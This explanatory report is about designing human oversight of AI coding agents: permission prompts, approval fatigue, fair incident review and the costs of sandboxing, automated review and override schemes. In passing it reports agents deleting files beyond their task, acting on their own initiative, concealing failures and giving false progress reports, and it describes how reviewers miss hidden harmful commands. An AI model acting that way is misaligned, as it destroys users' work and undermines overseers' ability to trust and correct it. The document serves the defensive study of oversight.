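Nobody has tested this prompt. The evidence for its parts comes from different experiments, and the parts may not work as well together. A company could show the old version to half its engineers and the new one to the rest, and use planted tests to compare the two versions. With 200 tests in each group, a rise in detection from 50% to 65% would be clear. The company should also count refusals of harmless deletions, since the new prompt may simply frighten people into refusing more often.

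### Asking about a plan, an action or the finished work

Asking people to approve a plan and leaving the rest to the agent can work when the agent has chosen the wrong goal. In Claude Code, people refuse plans far more often than single actions (39% against 3%). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 76 of its reports to wrong goals, including cases in which an agent deleted files that the user wanted to archive. If the agent had written "delete the old files" in a plan, the user could have corrected it in a few seconds.

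Plans are less useful for catching mistakes that appear only as the agent works. In 50 of the reports, the agent understood the task but went too far, for instance by searching the whole home folder for a file in one project. In 27, it used a tool wrongly. In one case, a plan to delete a file named "~" would have looked fine, but "~" is also shorthand for the user's home folder, and the agent deleted the home folder.

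A designer can choose when to ask by working out when the deciding fact becomes known. The engineer could have said at the planning stage that only branches on the laptop should be deleted, if the plan had raised the question. But nobody could have known then that three of the server's branches held unmerged work, because the agent hadn't yet listed them. For changes that are easy to reverse, the best time to ask may be at the end, when the person can review all the changes together, as in YoloFS.

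Plans are more useful if they set limits that software enforces. If the engineer approves "delete merged branches on this laptop", the agent can do that without another prompt, but an attempt to delete anything on the server triggers a new request. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a survey reporting that many commercial agents make users choose between burdensome manual approval and opaque automated decisions. Enforced limits would also ease that tradeoff.

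### The cost of friction and detail

The rewritten prompt has 78 words and takes about 20 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, not counting the typing. At $90 an hour, reading it costs 50 cents, compared with 20 cents for the 8-second review in the earlier examples.

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the prompt arranged by consequence took 17 seconds longer than the short description, which costs $0.42. People also refused 5.8 percentage points more of the legitimate requests. If each wrongful refusal wastes $7.50, as in the earlier example, that adds about $0.44 per prompt. But people caught 31 percentage points more of the unsafe requests. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, the better prompt is worth its extra cost when the harm is above about $280. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the harm has to be above $28,000. Deleting server branches, where 1 request in 100 is harmful and the harm is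 $1,800, is well above the threshold, and a test run is far below it. The gain in detection might be smaller in a real office, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe and the participants had nothing else to do.

Friction also uses up people's patience. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested a design in which people had to swipe the mouse across the important text. It took a median of 37 seconds the first time and under 5 seconds after practice, but still added 3 or 4 seconds to every dialog. Engineers who meet such obstacles all day are likely to switch to something else, as Sunshine's participants asked to do. With a coding agent, that often means switching to a mode without prompts.

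The long form therefore has to be rare. Using it for 2 of an engineer's 60 daily prompts adds about half a minute a day, but using it for all 60 adds 17 minutes, and the engineer will soon type "server" without reading the line above it.

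## Responding when an overseer approves something harmful

Even a well-designed prompt will sometimes get the wrong answer. Suppose the engineer in the short coding session clicks "yes" on the original sixth prompt, and the agent deletes 14 branches from the shared server, including three with colleagues' unmerged work. A manager opens the log and finds the engineer's name, the time and the word "approved". The manager could easily respond by telling the engineer to be more careful and sending everyone on a training course. Security departments responded to bad passwords in much the same way for years, and researchers have studied how well the blame and the training work.

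### Why staff broke password rules

In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) questioned the common view that people had bad passwords because they were careless. They collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half from a technology company and the rest from organisations around the world. Then they interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction firm.

Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down, and the true share may be higher because the other half left the question blank. Many people had several passwords and had to keep changing them, so they used series such as "name1" and "name2". These seemed easier to remember but were easy to confuse, so people wrote them down too.

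Some rules also clashed with the way people worked, and staff reasonably objected to them. The technology company gave each person a separate password for work that teams did together, and staff thought they should share one. At the construction firm, a department wanted staff to share passwords that protected personal information such as email, and the staff flatly refused.

Staff also knew little about the threat. One employee thought a stranger would have almost no chance of guessing a wife's maiden name. That might be true of a person typing guesses, but not of a program that tries every name in a list. Security departments had told users as little as possible because they believed secrecy made the protections harder to attack. Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle in which uninformed users behave insecurely, the department decides they are hopeless and tightens the rules, and the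 extra effort leads users to evade the rules more.

The study relies on self-reports, and people explaining a lapse have a motive to blame the rules. It also can't show how much better people would have behaved under better rules. But staff at the construction firm, where the threats were easy to see, took exemplary care of their own passwords, which is hard to explain if users are careless by nature.

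### Three reasons for breaking security policy

Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, looked at security policies more broadly. They interviewed 126 employees of an energy company and surveyed 1,256. Their findings come from a subset of the interviews, plus everything the 126 interviewees said about access to files and systems. The employees' reasons for breaking policy fell into three groups. The last column of the table adds a likely equivalent of each for someone overseeing an agent.

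| Reason | Example from the energy company | Equivalent for an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Complying takes too much effort | Half shared passwords, because getting a colleague proper access "would take ages" | Approving a script unread because tracing it would take ten minutes |
| The person sees no need to comply | People thought that nobody could recover deleted files from a lost USB drive | Approving a deletion in the belief that Git can always undo it |
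| Complying is impossible | The company's encrypted drives were too small for the files | Judging a deletion from a prompt that doesn't name the branches |

Better information would help with the second reason, but the encrypted drives would still be too small. The survey also suggests that people often know they are taking a risk. In one scenario, a team had a deadline, some members couldn't open the files they needed, and fixing their access would take about a week. The most popular response, which 32.6% chose, was to email the restricted files to the whole group. The people who chose it rated its severity at 4 out of 5. In their comments, most described the harm from missing the deadline as certain and the security risk as only possible.

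Managers often went along with this. Some told interviewers that new project members normally used someone else's login until their own access came through. Kirlappos and colleagues call such organisations complicit, because they reward productivity, leave obstructive rules in place and rarely carry out the punishments they threaten. One of the researchers had studied another company that declared any breach of its main security rules grounds for instant dismissal, but would have had to dismiss half its workforce every month to enforce this.

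People who break a security rule may still try to work securely. In *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) used 118 interviews at a large multinational energy company to identify a response between compliance and defiance, in which staff who can't follow the official policy devise their own protection. Some staff, for example, wiped their unencrypted drives straight after use. Similarly, an engineer who approves an agent's commands without reading them may back up the whole repository every morning. An investigator should ask about such habits, because they show which official checks people have given up on and what they consider a workable substitute.

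### How the same blame could fall on overseers of agents

Companies that sell AI products already tell users to check the results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list guidelines and interface messages that ask people to "audit", "review" and "double-check" AI output, and argue that users have almost no means of doing so. Google's help page for its browser agent, described earlier, goes further and makes users responsible for the agent's mistakes. Such statements are easy for a company to add, and after an accident they can make users look as if they ignored instructions.

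The approval log can have the same effect. The technology company in Adams and Sasse's study insisted on individual passwords partly to record who had done what. Only one user had considered that anyone might track them, and that user made certain transactions with colleagues' passwords so that if anything went wrong "they get it in the neck, not you", which means the log would have recorded the wrong person. An agent's approval log will usually identify the right person, but it doesn't record what that person understood or had a chance to find out.

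If a log records only a name and a time, the company can prove that someone clicked "yes" but can't claim that they agreed to lose three branches of unmerged work. A fairer log would also store the exact text of the prompt, the choices it offered, how long it was on screen and how many prompts came before it. It would distinguish a person's click from an approval that a standing rule or an automated reviewer gave on their behalf.

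The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, even if the operator had little control over what happened. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the blamed operator may protect the technology and its makers in the same way. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after the speed sensors iced over, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They made serious errors, but the design of the automation had helped put them in that position.

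Elish's idea comes from case studies, which can't show how often people are blamed unfairly. It also fits the engineer imperfectly. A pilot in a stall may have no easy way out, but the engineer could have prevented the deletion with one click on "no". The engineer lacked the information that would have given a reason to click it. An investigator who asks only whether the person could have stopped the action will therefore nearly always find the person at fault.

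### Whether overseeing agents weakens skill

Relying on the agent may also have made the engineer worse at spotting a bad command. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities it requires. Their August 2026 position paper reports no experiment of its own, so all its measured evidence comes from other researchers.

Studies of generative AI found people using shortcuts to judge its output, such as treating fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers similarly assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Evidence on mental effort includes an early finding that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity. Writing about industrial automation in 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that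 the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the rare moments when it fails.

These findings make a loss of oversight skill plausible, but they don't establish it. Writing an essay is very different from reviewing commands, and someone who takes a shortcut may still know how to do the job properly. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop, which is so far only an argument. If a developer trains an agent on what users approve, the agent could learn from tired overseers' clicks that confident, easily skimmed summaries work best, and those summaries would then make people check even less.

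Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will simply adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, and nobody knows how much overseers might improve with practice and good feedback.

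Their remedies include having staff regularly do the underlying work without AI, rotating people between tasks, and having overseers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. They accept that tracking overseers' performance is workplace surveillance, and that a company might reuse the data in performance reviews. A company could test the claim about skill fairly cheaply by picking half its engineers at random to work one day a week without the agent, then comparing the two groups' results on planted tests after six months.

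### Field trials of phishing training

Training is the usual response to a person's mistake, and the best evidence on it comes from studies of phishing. In a typical programme, the company sends staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who falls for one lands on a page that explains the mistake. Four large trials compared trained and untrained employees during their ordinary work: *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021); *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024); *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025); and *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025).

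| Trial | Employees | Fake emails per person | Result for trained staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues, 2021 | 14,733 | 8 in 15 months | 27% more dangerous actions, such as entering a password |
| Lain and colleagues, 2024 | 4,554 | 3 in 6 weeks | Fewer people fell for all three emails |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | 8 in 8 months | Failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | 1 | No significant difference |

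The trial by Ho and colleagues at a large healthcare organisation in California gives the best evidence on why training does so little. The content of the email mattered far more than the training. Only 1.8% of people clicked the link in an email about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked the link in one about a change to the vacation policy. Rozema and Davis found a similar pattern at a financial technology company, where the click rate was 7% for phishing emails that were easy to spot and 15% for hard ones. By the end of the healthcare trial, 56% of staff had clicked at least once, so a careless minority can't explain the problem.

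The healthcare staff also had to take a general security course every year, but those who had just finished it did no better than those who had taken it many months before. People often didn't read the pages that appeared after a mistake. More than half of the visits lasted less than 10 seconds, and people completed the training only 24% of the time.

Training seems to have done harm in the 2021 trial. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of the people who remembered the training page said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had rescued them from a real attack. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation for the harm is tentative.

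The same trial also tested a design change, showing some employees a short warning above each fake email that it looked suspicious. These employees took 998 dangerous actions, a third as many as the 2,994 in an equally large group without warnings. A longer warning that gave reasons did about as well. The test somewhat overstated the warnings' benefit, because the company put them only on its own fake emails and so never raised a false alarm, but they still did better than training, which increased dangerous actions.

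None of these trials involved AI agents, so they allow only a rough estimate of how much each approach would help. In Ho and colleagues' statistical model, training cut the odds of failing a test by 9.5%. If an engineer approves half of all harmful requests, the same cut in odds would raise the share they catch from 50% to about 52.5%. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the best prompt raised the share of unsafe requests that people refused by 31 percentage points. The two results come from very different settings, but a company with money for only one project should probably rewrite the prompt rather than train its staff.

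### When training does help

The 2024 trial found that training helped people who had fallen for at least one of its three emails. About 10 of 127 such people in the untrained group fell for all three, compared with 1 of 151 in the trained group. The shares who fell for exactly two were much closer, at 23.6% in the untrained group and 21.2% in the trained group. Another group got no training page, only an email after each failure, copied to their manager. The first of these emails warned that another failure would mean compulsory training. About 2 of 136 people in this group fell for all three, and the group clicked on fewer links than the trained group.

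Lain and colleagues conclude that phishing training helps mainly as a reminder and that its content adds little. Even employees who had failed repeatedly told them that the training contained nothing new or useful. They see phishing as a problem of attention more than knowledge, and approval fatigue is surely similar. The engineer who deleted the branches probably already understood what deleting them meant, so a lesson on it would probably help little.

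Other studies give more support to the lesson itself. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 field experiment with 355 university students and staff, in which mindfulness training reduced susceptibility more than extra training in rules did. In the healthcare trial, people who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later than people who received one and didn't finish. The interactive lesson may have taught them something. If they were simply more careful people, we would expect those who finished a page of plain text to have a similar advantage, but they didn't.

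Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies of security training for ordinary users. Training improved knowledge and attitudes by 1.02 standard deviations, where 0.2 is considered a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The estimate for behaviour was 0.36, with a range from −0.09 to 0.80, so training may not improve behaviour at all. If a company quizzes its overseers after a course, they will probably score well, but the company will learn little about whether they will catch a bad command.

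Training makes the most sense when the investigation finds that the overseer didn't know a particular fact. An engineer who doesn't know that "python3 setup.py" can run any code in that file needs to be told, much as the employee with the guessable password needed to hear how password cracking works. The explanation takes five minutes, and only people who don't already know the fact need to hear it.

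### Costs of fake phishing emails

Fake phishing emails can also do harm. *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources* (Brunken, Buckmann et al., 2023) rejects the common view that such campaigns are a quick and cheap way to train staff, and notes that other researchers have pointed to lost productivity and trust. In the 2021 trial, the company had to cancel a planned email, a fake request from the chief executive, because it caused too much confusion.

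The evidence on stress is less settled. In *Simulated Stress*, Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2024) studied how one simulated phishing campaign affected employees and called for more research on whether such campaigns raise stress. The 25 employees interviewed for the 2024 trial were mostly positive about the tests, but they had volunteered for the interviews and their company had run such tests for years.

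Planted tests of an agent's overseers carry similar risks, especially if a failed test leads to a reprimand.

### The case for holding people responsible

Some overseers are negligent. The employee who used colleagues' passwords to avoid being tracked knew what he was doing, and the design of the password system does not excuse him. The same is true of an engineer who secretly disables a check the team agreed on. Kirlappos and colleagues are very critical of threats, but they still want organisations to visibly punish employees who abuse trust, once those organisations have made their rules workable.

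Professionals also accept duties that other people don't have. A pharmacist who dispenses the wrong drug can't escape responsibility by blaming a hard-to-read label. But pharmacists have years of training and the authority to refuse a prescription, and checking prescriptions is central to their job. An engineer has accepted a similar duty if the company has named them to approve deletions on the shared server and set aside time for it, but has accepted much less if they only wanted a login test fixed and got a prompt about branches.

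Accountability may also make people more attentive. The emails copied to the manager worked about as well as training and reduced clicks more. This is decent evidence that mild consequences help, but the trial can't separate the effect of involving the manager from the effect of learning that one had failed, because nobody told the comparison group that they had fallen for a test. The consequence was also only a course that takes a few minutes, so the trial doesn't show how threats of dismissal would work.

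Heavier punishment could easily backfire, because people who expect it have a reason not to report a mistake. In the 2021 trial, 6% of those who fell for a fake email and didn't get the training page reported it immediately, although the company had given everyone a report button. With agents, reporting early can save a lot of money. If the engineer speaks up the same afternoon, colleagues can probably restore the three branches from copies on their laptops, but a week later some of those copies may be gone.

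Responsibility can also be shared. The engineer may have been careless, and the prompt may have been one that most careful people would also have approved. If the company addresses only the engineer's carelessness, the other 49 engineers will still get the same prompt.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that builds a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the builder must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what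 a machine suggests.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An employer that tells a junior employee to supervise an agent but lets only managers stop it would have trouble meeting this requirement.

These articles apply only to high-risk uses. They would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit, but not a coding agent that tidies up branches. As passed in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers have been revising the timetable, so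 companies should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to them.

Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind specify what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at every decision. For example, a builder might try to meet the duty on automation bias with a paragraph in the manual, but the evidence on training suggests that people would then know about the bias and behave much as before. Still, the Act focuses on what the builder and the employer did to make oversight possible, and a company can examine the same thing for systems the Act doesn't cover.

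### Four questions to ask after an incident

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied the use of AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. They concluded that an overseer needs enough knowledge of the system, a sufficient view of its actions, real control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. They want builders and deployers to share responsibility for providing all four. An investigator can check for these conditions, and for overload, with the four questions below.

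The order of the questions matters because more time wouldn't have helped an overseer who couldn't have seen the harm, and the right to refuse is of little use without time to consider the request. Before asking any questions, the company should restore what it can and save the prompt, the agent's full record of actions and the settings in force. The details of the deleted branches are again invented.

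1. Could the person see the harm? Reproduce the prompt exactly as it appeared. Anyone who already knows about the lost work will find the danger obvious, so show the prompt to people who don't, ideally as a planted test during similar work. If 8 of 10 colleagues also approve it, the main fault is in the prompt, and its designer should fix it. The investigator should also compare what the agent told the engineer with what it actually did, since agents sometimes conceal failures.

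2. Did the person have time? The log shows that the engineer answered in three seconds, which looks careless. But the investigator should also estimate how long a proper check would have taken. Finding out who owned the 14 branches would have taken perhaps five minutes, and the team had a release due in ten. If there wasn't enough time, the company can let the agent carry on with other work while a risky request waits, or ban such clean-ups just before a release.

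3. Could the person refuse without penalty? Ask what would have happened if the engineer had clicked "no". The prompt offered no safe alternative, so the clean-up would have stopped, and the manager tracks how many tasks each engineer closes. It also helps to look at the last few refusals in the team and see whether anyone complained about them. Mitchell and colleagues advise against giving oversight to someone who benefits from the approval, and here the engineer got to finish the task. For deletions on the shared server, the company could send the request to the people whose branches are at stake.

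4. What was the person's load? Count the prompts the engineer had already answered that day, and ask about other demands on their attention. Suppose this was the fifty-second. In the invented measurements from the section on load, engineers refused only 36% of planted commands at that point in the day. About two in three would therefore have approved a comparable request, and the company already had the figures. The person who sets the limit on prompts should have to explain why it was so high.

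Suppose instead that the engineer had approved the deletion after seeing the rewritten prompt from the previous section, with a free afternoon and only two earlier prompts that day. It would then be fair to hold the engineer responsible. A conversation is probably enough for a single lapse. If it happens again, the company could take away the engineer's permission to delete anything on the server, which would protect colleagues even if the engineer doesn't become more careful.

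If the answer to any of the first three questions is "no", or the load was too high, the incident report should include a repair, a date and someone with the authority to make it. After the repair, the company should repeat the planted test with the new prompt or the lower limit. If 8 of 10 engineers still approve the deletion, the repair has failed, and the company should block the command or make the deletion reversible.

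## A worked oversight plan for one engineer

An engineer who sets up several coding agents has to decide what to confine, what to leave to software and what to judge in person. Suppose the agents make 1,000 tool calls a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Over 100 working days that makes 100,000 calls, 10 of them harmful. The engineer could choose between three schemes:

- Scheme A: the engineer answers a permission prompt for every call.
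- Scheme B: a sandbox or a backup takes care of 900 calls a day, and automated review checks the other 100. The engineer looks at each call that the review flags and may approve it. The engineer also reads two plans a day.
- Scheme C: the same as B, except that a flagged call stays blocked. The engineer can only help the agent find another way.

### Where the numbers come from

| Input | Value | Source |
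|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,000 a day | Assumed |
| Harmful calls | 1 in 10,000 | Assumed |
| Time per prompt in A | 8 seconds | Measured: 142 seconds for 18 prompts in Yan's experiment |
| Harmful calls the engineer refuses in A | 5% | Measured: Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts |
| Confined or reversible calls | 900 a day | Assumed |
| Harmful calls among those 900 | 2 of the 10, with no lasting damage | Assumed |
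| Harmful calls the review catches | 89% | Measured: Anthropic's planted commands |
| Flagged harmful calls the engineer approves in B | 46% | Measured: Yan's participants |
| Flagged calls | 5 a day, 1 minute each | Assumed |
| Plans | 2 a day, 5 minutes each | Assumed |

A thousand calls a day is heavy use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical Claude Code session had about four prompts, and that each prompt set off about 10 actions on average. At that rate, a thousand calls would take about 25 typical sessions a day.

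Confining 900 of the calls looks achievable, since 93% of actions in OpenAI's snapshot stayed inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls appeared irreversible, although Claude made that judgement with little information about the systems the calls affected.

The rate of harmful calls is the weakest input. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 16,118 episodes in 20,574 real sessions in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. Of these, 90.5% led to wasted effort and lost trust rather than irreversible damage. If all the rest did lasting damage, and sessions averaged 59 tool calls, as in a set of 6,000 sessions that the paper cites, about 1 call in 800 was harmful. But many of the episodes involved faulty code or false progress reports, which a permission check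 wouldn't stop. In 10.2% of the episodes, the agent went beyond its task on its own initiative. If these did lasting damage as often as the others, about 1 call in 7,800 was harmful in this way.

OpenAI's internal monitoring suggests a lower rate. Across tens of millions of coding runs, it produced about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. But the monitoring was meant to detect misaligned models, so it may not count an accidental mistake with a server branch.

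### What each scheme lets through

| Over 100 working days | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's time per day | 2.2 hours | 15 minutes | 15 minutes, plus time lost to wrong blocks |
| Harmful calls the review misses | – | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Harmful calls the engineer approves | 9.5 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Harmful calls that pass | 9.5 | 4.2 | 0.9 |

In B and C, confinement deals with 2 of the 10 harmful calls, and the other 8 reach the review. Let m be that number, r the share the review catches and a the share of flagged harmful calls that the engineer approves. Then:

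harmful calls that pass = m × (1 − r) + m × r × a

In B this is 8 × 0.11 + 8 × 0.89 × 0.46, or about 4.2. In C the engineer can't approve flagged calls, so a is zero and only the first term remains, about 0.9. The difference of 3.3 calls comes entirely from the engineer's power to override. A better reviewer would barely help B, because even if the review caught every harmful call, the engineer would still release 3.7 of them.

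The 46% comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which people approved 142 of the 308 overreaching actions that a model referred to them. Engineers might do better when the harms are more serious. But the engineer may be quicker to override flags in scheme B, because only about 1 in 70 is right, whereas 7 of every 10 referred actions in that experiment were overreach. If the engineer approved only 24% of harmful calls, as people did with the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, B would let 2.6 through. If the engineer approved 86%, as Anthropic's testers did, B would let 7.0 through.

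Scheme A depends just as heavily on the engineer. It would beat B if the engineer refused more than 58% of harmful calls in A and approved 46% in B, but it seems unlikely that anyone would be that much more careful with 1,000 prompts a day than with five. If the engineer refused 64% in both, A would let 3.6 harmful calls through and B 3.4. To match C, the engineer in A would have to refuse 91%.

### What scheme C costs in blocked work

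The review flags 500 calls in 100 days, and about 493 of them are harmless. In B the engineer can release these in the minute already counted. If each takes another five minutes to work around in C, the engineer loses 41 hours, or about 25 minutes a day. The daily total is then 40 minutes, still far below A's 2.2 hours. (A has wrongful refusals too. At Claude Code's 3% refusal rate, the engineer would turn down 30 calls a day.)

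At $90 an hour, the 41 hours cost about $3,700 and prevent 3.3 harmful calls, or roughly $1,130 per call prevented. That is worth paying to prevent the $1,800 branch deletion from the earlier example, but not to prevent a $500 mistake. The engineer should therefore remove the override only for kinds of action that can do serious damage.

The estimate of five flags a day may be too high. Anthropic found that its review wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, the engineer would see about 40 wrong blocks in 100 days, and C would cost about $90 for each harmful call it prevents.

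Existing products mix the two schemes. Claude Code's ban on sending secrets to outside services works like C, while Codex has a narrow override. According to OpenAI, a user can pick a recently refused action and approve it for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action. The reviewer sees the approval but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. This would suit wrong blocks well, since the engineer can allow one blocked action without also allowing similar commands.

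Scheme C also depends on the engineer not bypassing its blocks. Most engineers can copy a blocked command into their own terminal, and 493 wrong blocks could make this a habit. If they did this for a quarter of the harmful calls, 1.8 more would pass and C would lose over half of its advantage.

### What happens when the inputs change

| Change to the starting inputs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
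| None | 9.5 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Review misses 17% | 9.5 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Review misses 70% | 9.5 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| 1 call in 1,000 is harmful | 95 | 42 | 8.8 |
| Confinement fails for the 2 harmful calls it holds | 9.5 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| Confinement holds 5 harmful calls and fails for all of them | 9.5 | 7.6 | 5.6 |

A miss rate of 17%, which Anthropic found on real cases of overreach, changes little. The 70% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Code's auto mode soon after its release. It used 128 requests written to make the user's aim clear but leave the exact target or the risk vague, much like "clean up old branches". The review missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it saw and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. At those rates, the engineer in C would face 32 wrong blocks a day and spend more than three hours on them, longer than it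 takes to answer every prompt in A. Most of an engineer's requests are clearer than these, so this is close to a worst case. But an engineer whose review performs this badly should fix the review before giving up the override, because the override then accounts for only about 1 of the 6.7 harmful calls that pass in B.

A tenfold rise in harmful calls multiplies every result by ten and does not change the ranking. Scheme C would then let a harmful call through about every 11 working days instead of every 114. Each harmful call it prevents would also cost less, about $110, because the number of wrong blocks hardly changes.

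The engineer has some influence over this rate. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents in about 7,500 runs on harmless tasks. When the researchers removed the sentence that said what the agent was authorised to do, the share of Claude Code runs with unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). The two daily plans are a good place for such a sentence, for example "delete branches only on this laptop". The calculation leaves out any harm the plans prevent, so it may underrate B and C.

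Harm in the confined calls is the most worrying change, because neither the review nor the engineer looks at them. In Ji and colleagues' test, 36.8% of the actions that changed anything were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. Anthropic warns that a sandbox with network access can still leak any data the agent can read. A familiar command can also do different things in different projects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which deletes temporary build files in one project and the source code and its history in another. A backup inside the project folder would disappear too, so the engineer should keep it where the agent can't write.

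Wu and colleagues also tested automated checks on 102 tasks in which a script or build file hid the harm. With no check, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm. With auto mode's check, 62.7% did, although the researchers ran it with other companies' models. Their own system, Caper, takes a snapshot, runs the command with the network off, shows a reviewing model what changed, and then keeps or reverses the result. With Caper, 7.8% of the tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 1.0% of harmless versions of the same tasks. Without the report of what changed, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. An engineer could send some of the 900 confined calls through a check like this, since the median decision takes about three seconds and needs no person.

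Reversing an action is less reliable. On a broader set of tasks, Wu and colleagues found harm in 21.2% of runs when the agent could review and undo its own file changes, compared with 19.7% with no check. They point out that nobody can take back a credential once the agent has sent it.

If the review missed 70% and confinement also failed for five of the 10 harmful calls, C would let through 8.5 of them and B 9.2, hardly fewer than A.

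### Why the totals are not a forecast

No study has measured all three rates in one group of engineers. The 5% and the 89% come from Anthropic's experiment with obvious planted commands, but the harmful calls that remain after confinement may be much subtler. The 46% comes from members of the public on an imaginary trip.

Multiplying the rates also assumes that they are independent. The calls the review flags may be the most obvious ones, which an engineer would refuse more than 46% of the time. Scheme A's 2.2 hours is doubtful too, because nobody is likely to spend 8 seconds on each of 1,000 prompts. At 1.5 seconds each, A would take 25 minutes and probably catch even less.

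The calculation leaves out the times people step in without a prompt. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 9% of turns, and newer users in 5%. Some of those interruptions almost certainly stop harmful actions, but nobody has counted how many.

The ranking of B and C is more reliable than the totals. C lets fewer harmful calls through than B as long as engineers approve some flagged harmful calls and don't get around the blocks. Whether C is worth the blocked work depends on numbers that the engineer's company can collect.

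### A monthly review

The engineer won't learn much from counting accidents. In a month of 20 working days, scheme C would let through 0.18 harmful calls on average, so about 84% of months would have none, compared with about 43% under B. The review therefore has to measure each part of the plan separately. The table assumes that the engineer uses C for serious harms and B for the rest.

| What to measure each month | What the plan expects | Result that should change the plan |
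|---|---|---|
| Automated review on 100 harmful test actions, some hidden in scripts | Catches about 89 | Fewer than 80: block the missed kinds with fixed rules |
| Flagged calls, and the share that were harmless | 100 flags, nearly all harmless | More than 200 flags, or one command causing a fifth of them: adjust the sandbox or add a narrow rule |
| Planted tests that engineers approve after a flag | No more than 29% | Above 29%: remove the override for that kind of action |
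| A trial restore from backup, and an attempt to send a dummy secret out of the sandbox | The restore works and the secret stays in | Either fails: send the affected calls to review until someone fixes it |
| A second automated check of the month's 18,000 confined calls | 0.4 harmful calls | Two or more: move that kind of call to review |
| Blocked commands that the engineer ran by hand, and sessions without automated review | Almost none | Several: find out which wrong blocks caused them |

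C starts to save money when the engineer would approve more than 29% of the harmful calls that the review flags. If a harmful call costs $1,800, the 7.1 flagged in 100 days would do $12,800 of damage if the engineer approved them all. Approving 29% of them would cost about $3,700, the same as C's wrong blocks. A company should recalculate this break-even rate with its own figures, and it will be much lower if wrong blocks are rare. The company has to estimate the actual approval rate from planted tests pooled across a team, because one engineer takes too few.

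Most of the other figures are already in the logs. Trębacz and colleagues track how often Codex requests to leave the sandbox, how often the reviewer approves or refuses, how much delay the reviewer adds, how often users override it, and which commands it flags most. If the reviewer gets too many routine requests, OpenAI advises changing the sandbox's limits before instructing the reviewer to approve those requests.

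The engineer should also check which mode the sessions ran in. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code starts a session in Manual mode if auto mode isn't available, even where auto mode is the default. The engineer could therefore end up in scheme A without choosing it.

When an agent gets a new credential, some of the 900 confined calls may become able to do lasting damage. The engineer should sort the calls again before the agent uses the credential and, as with a new reviewing model, shouldn't wait until the end of the month.
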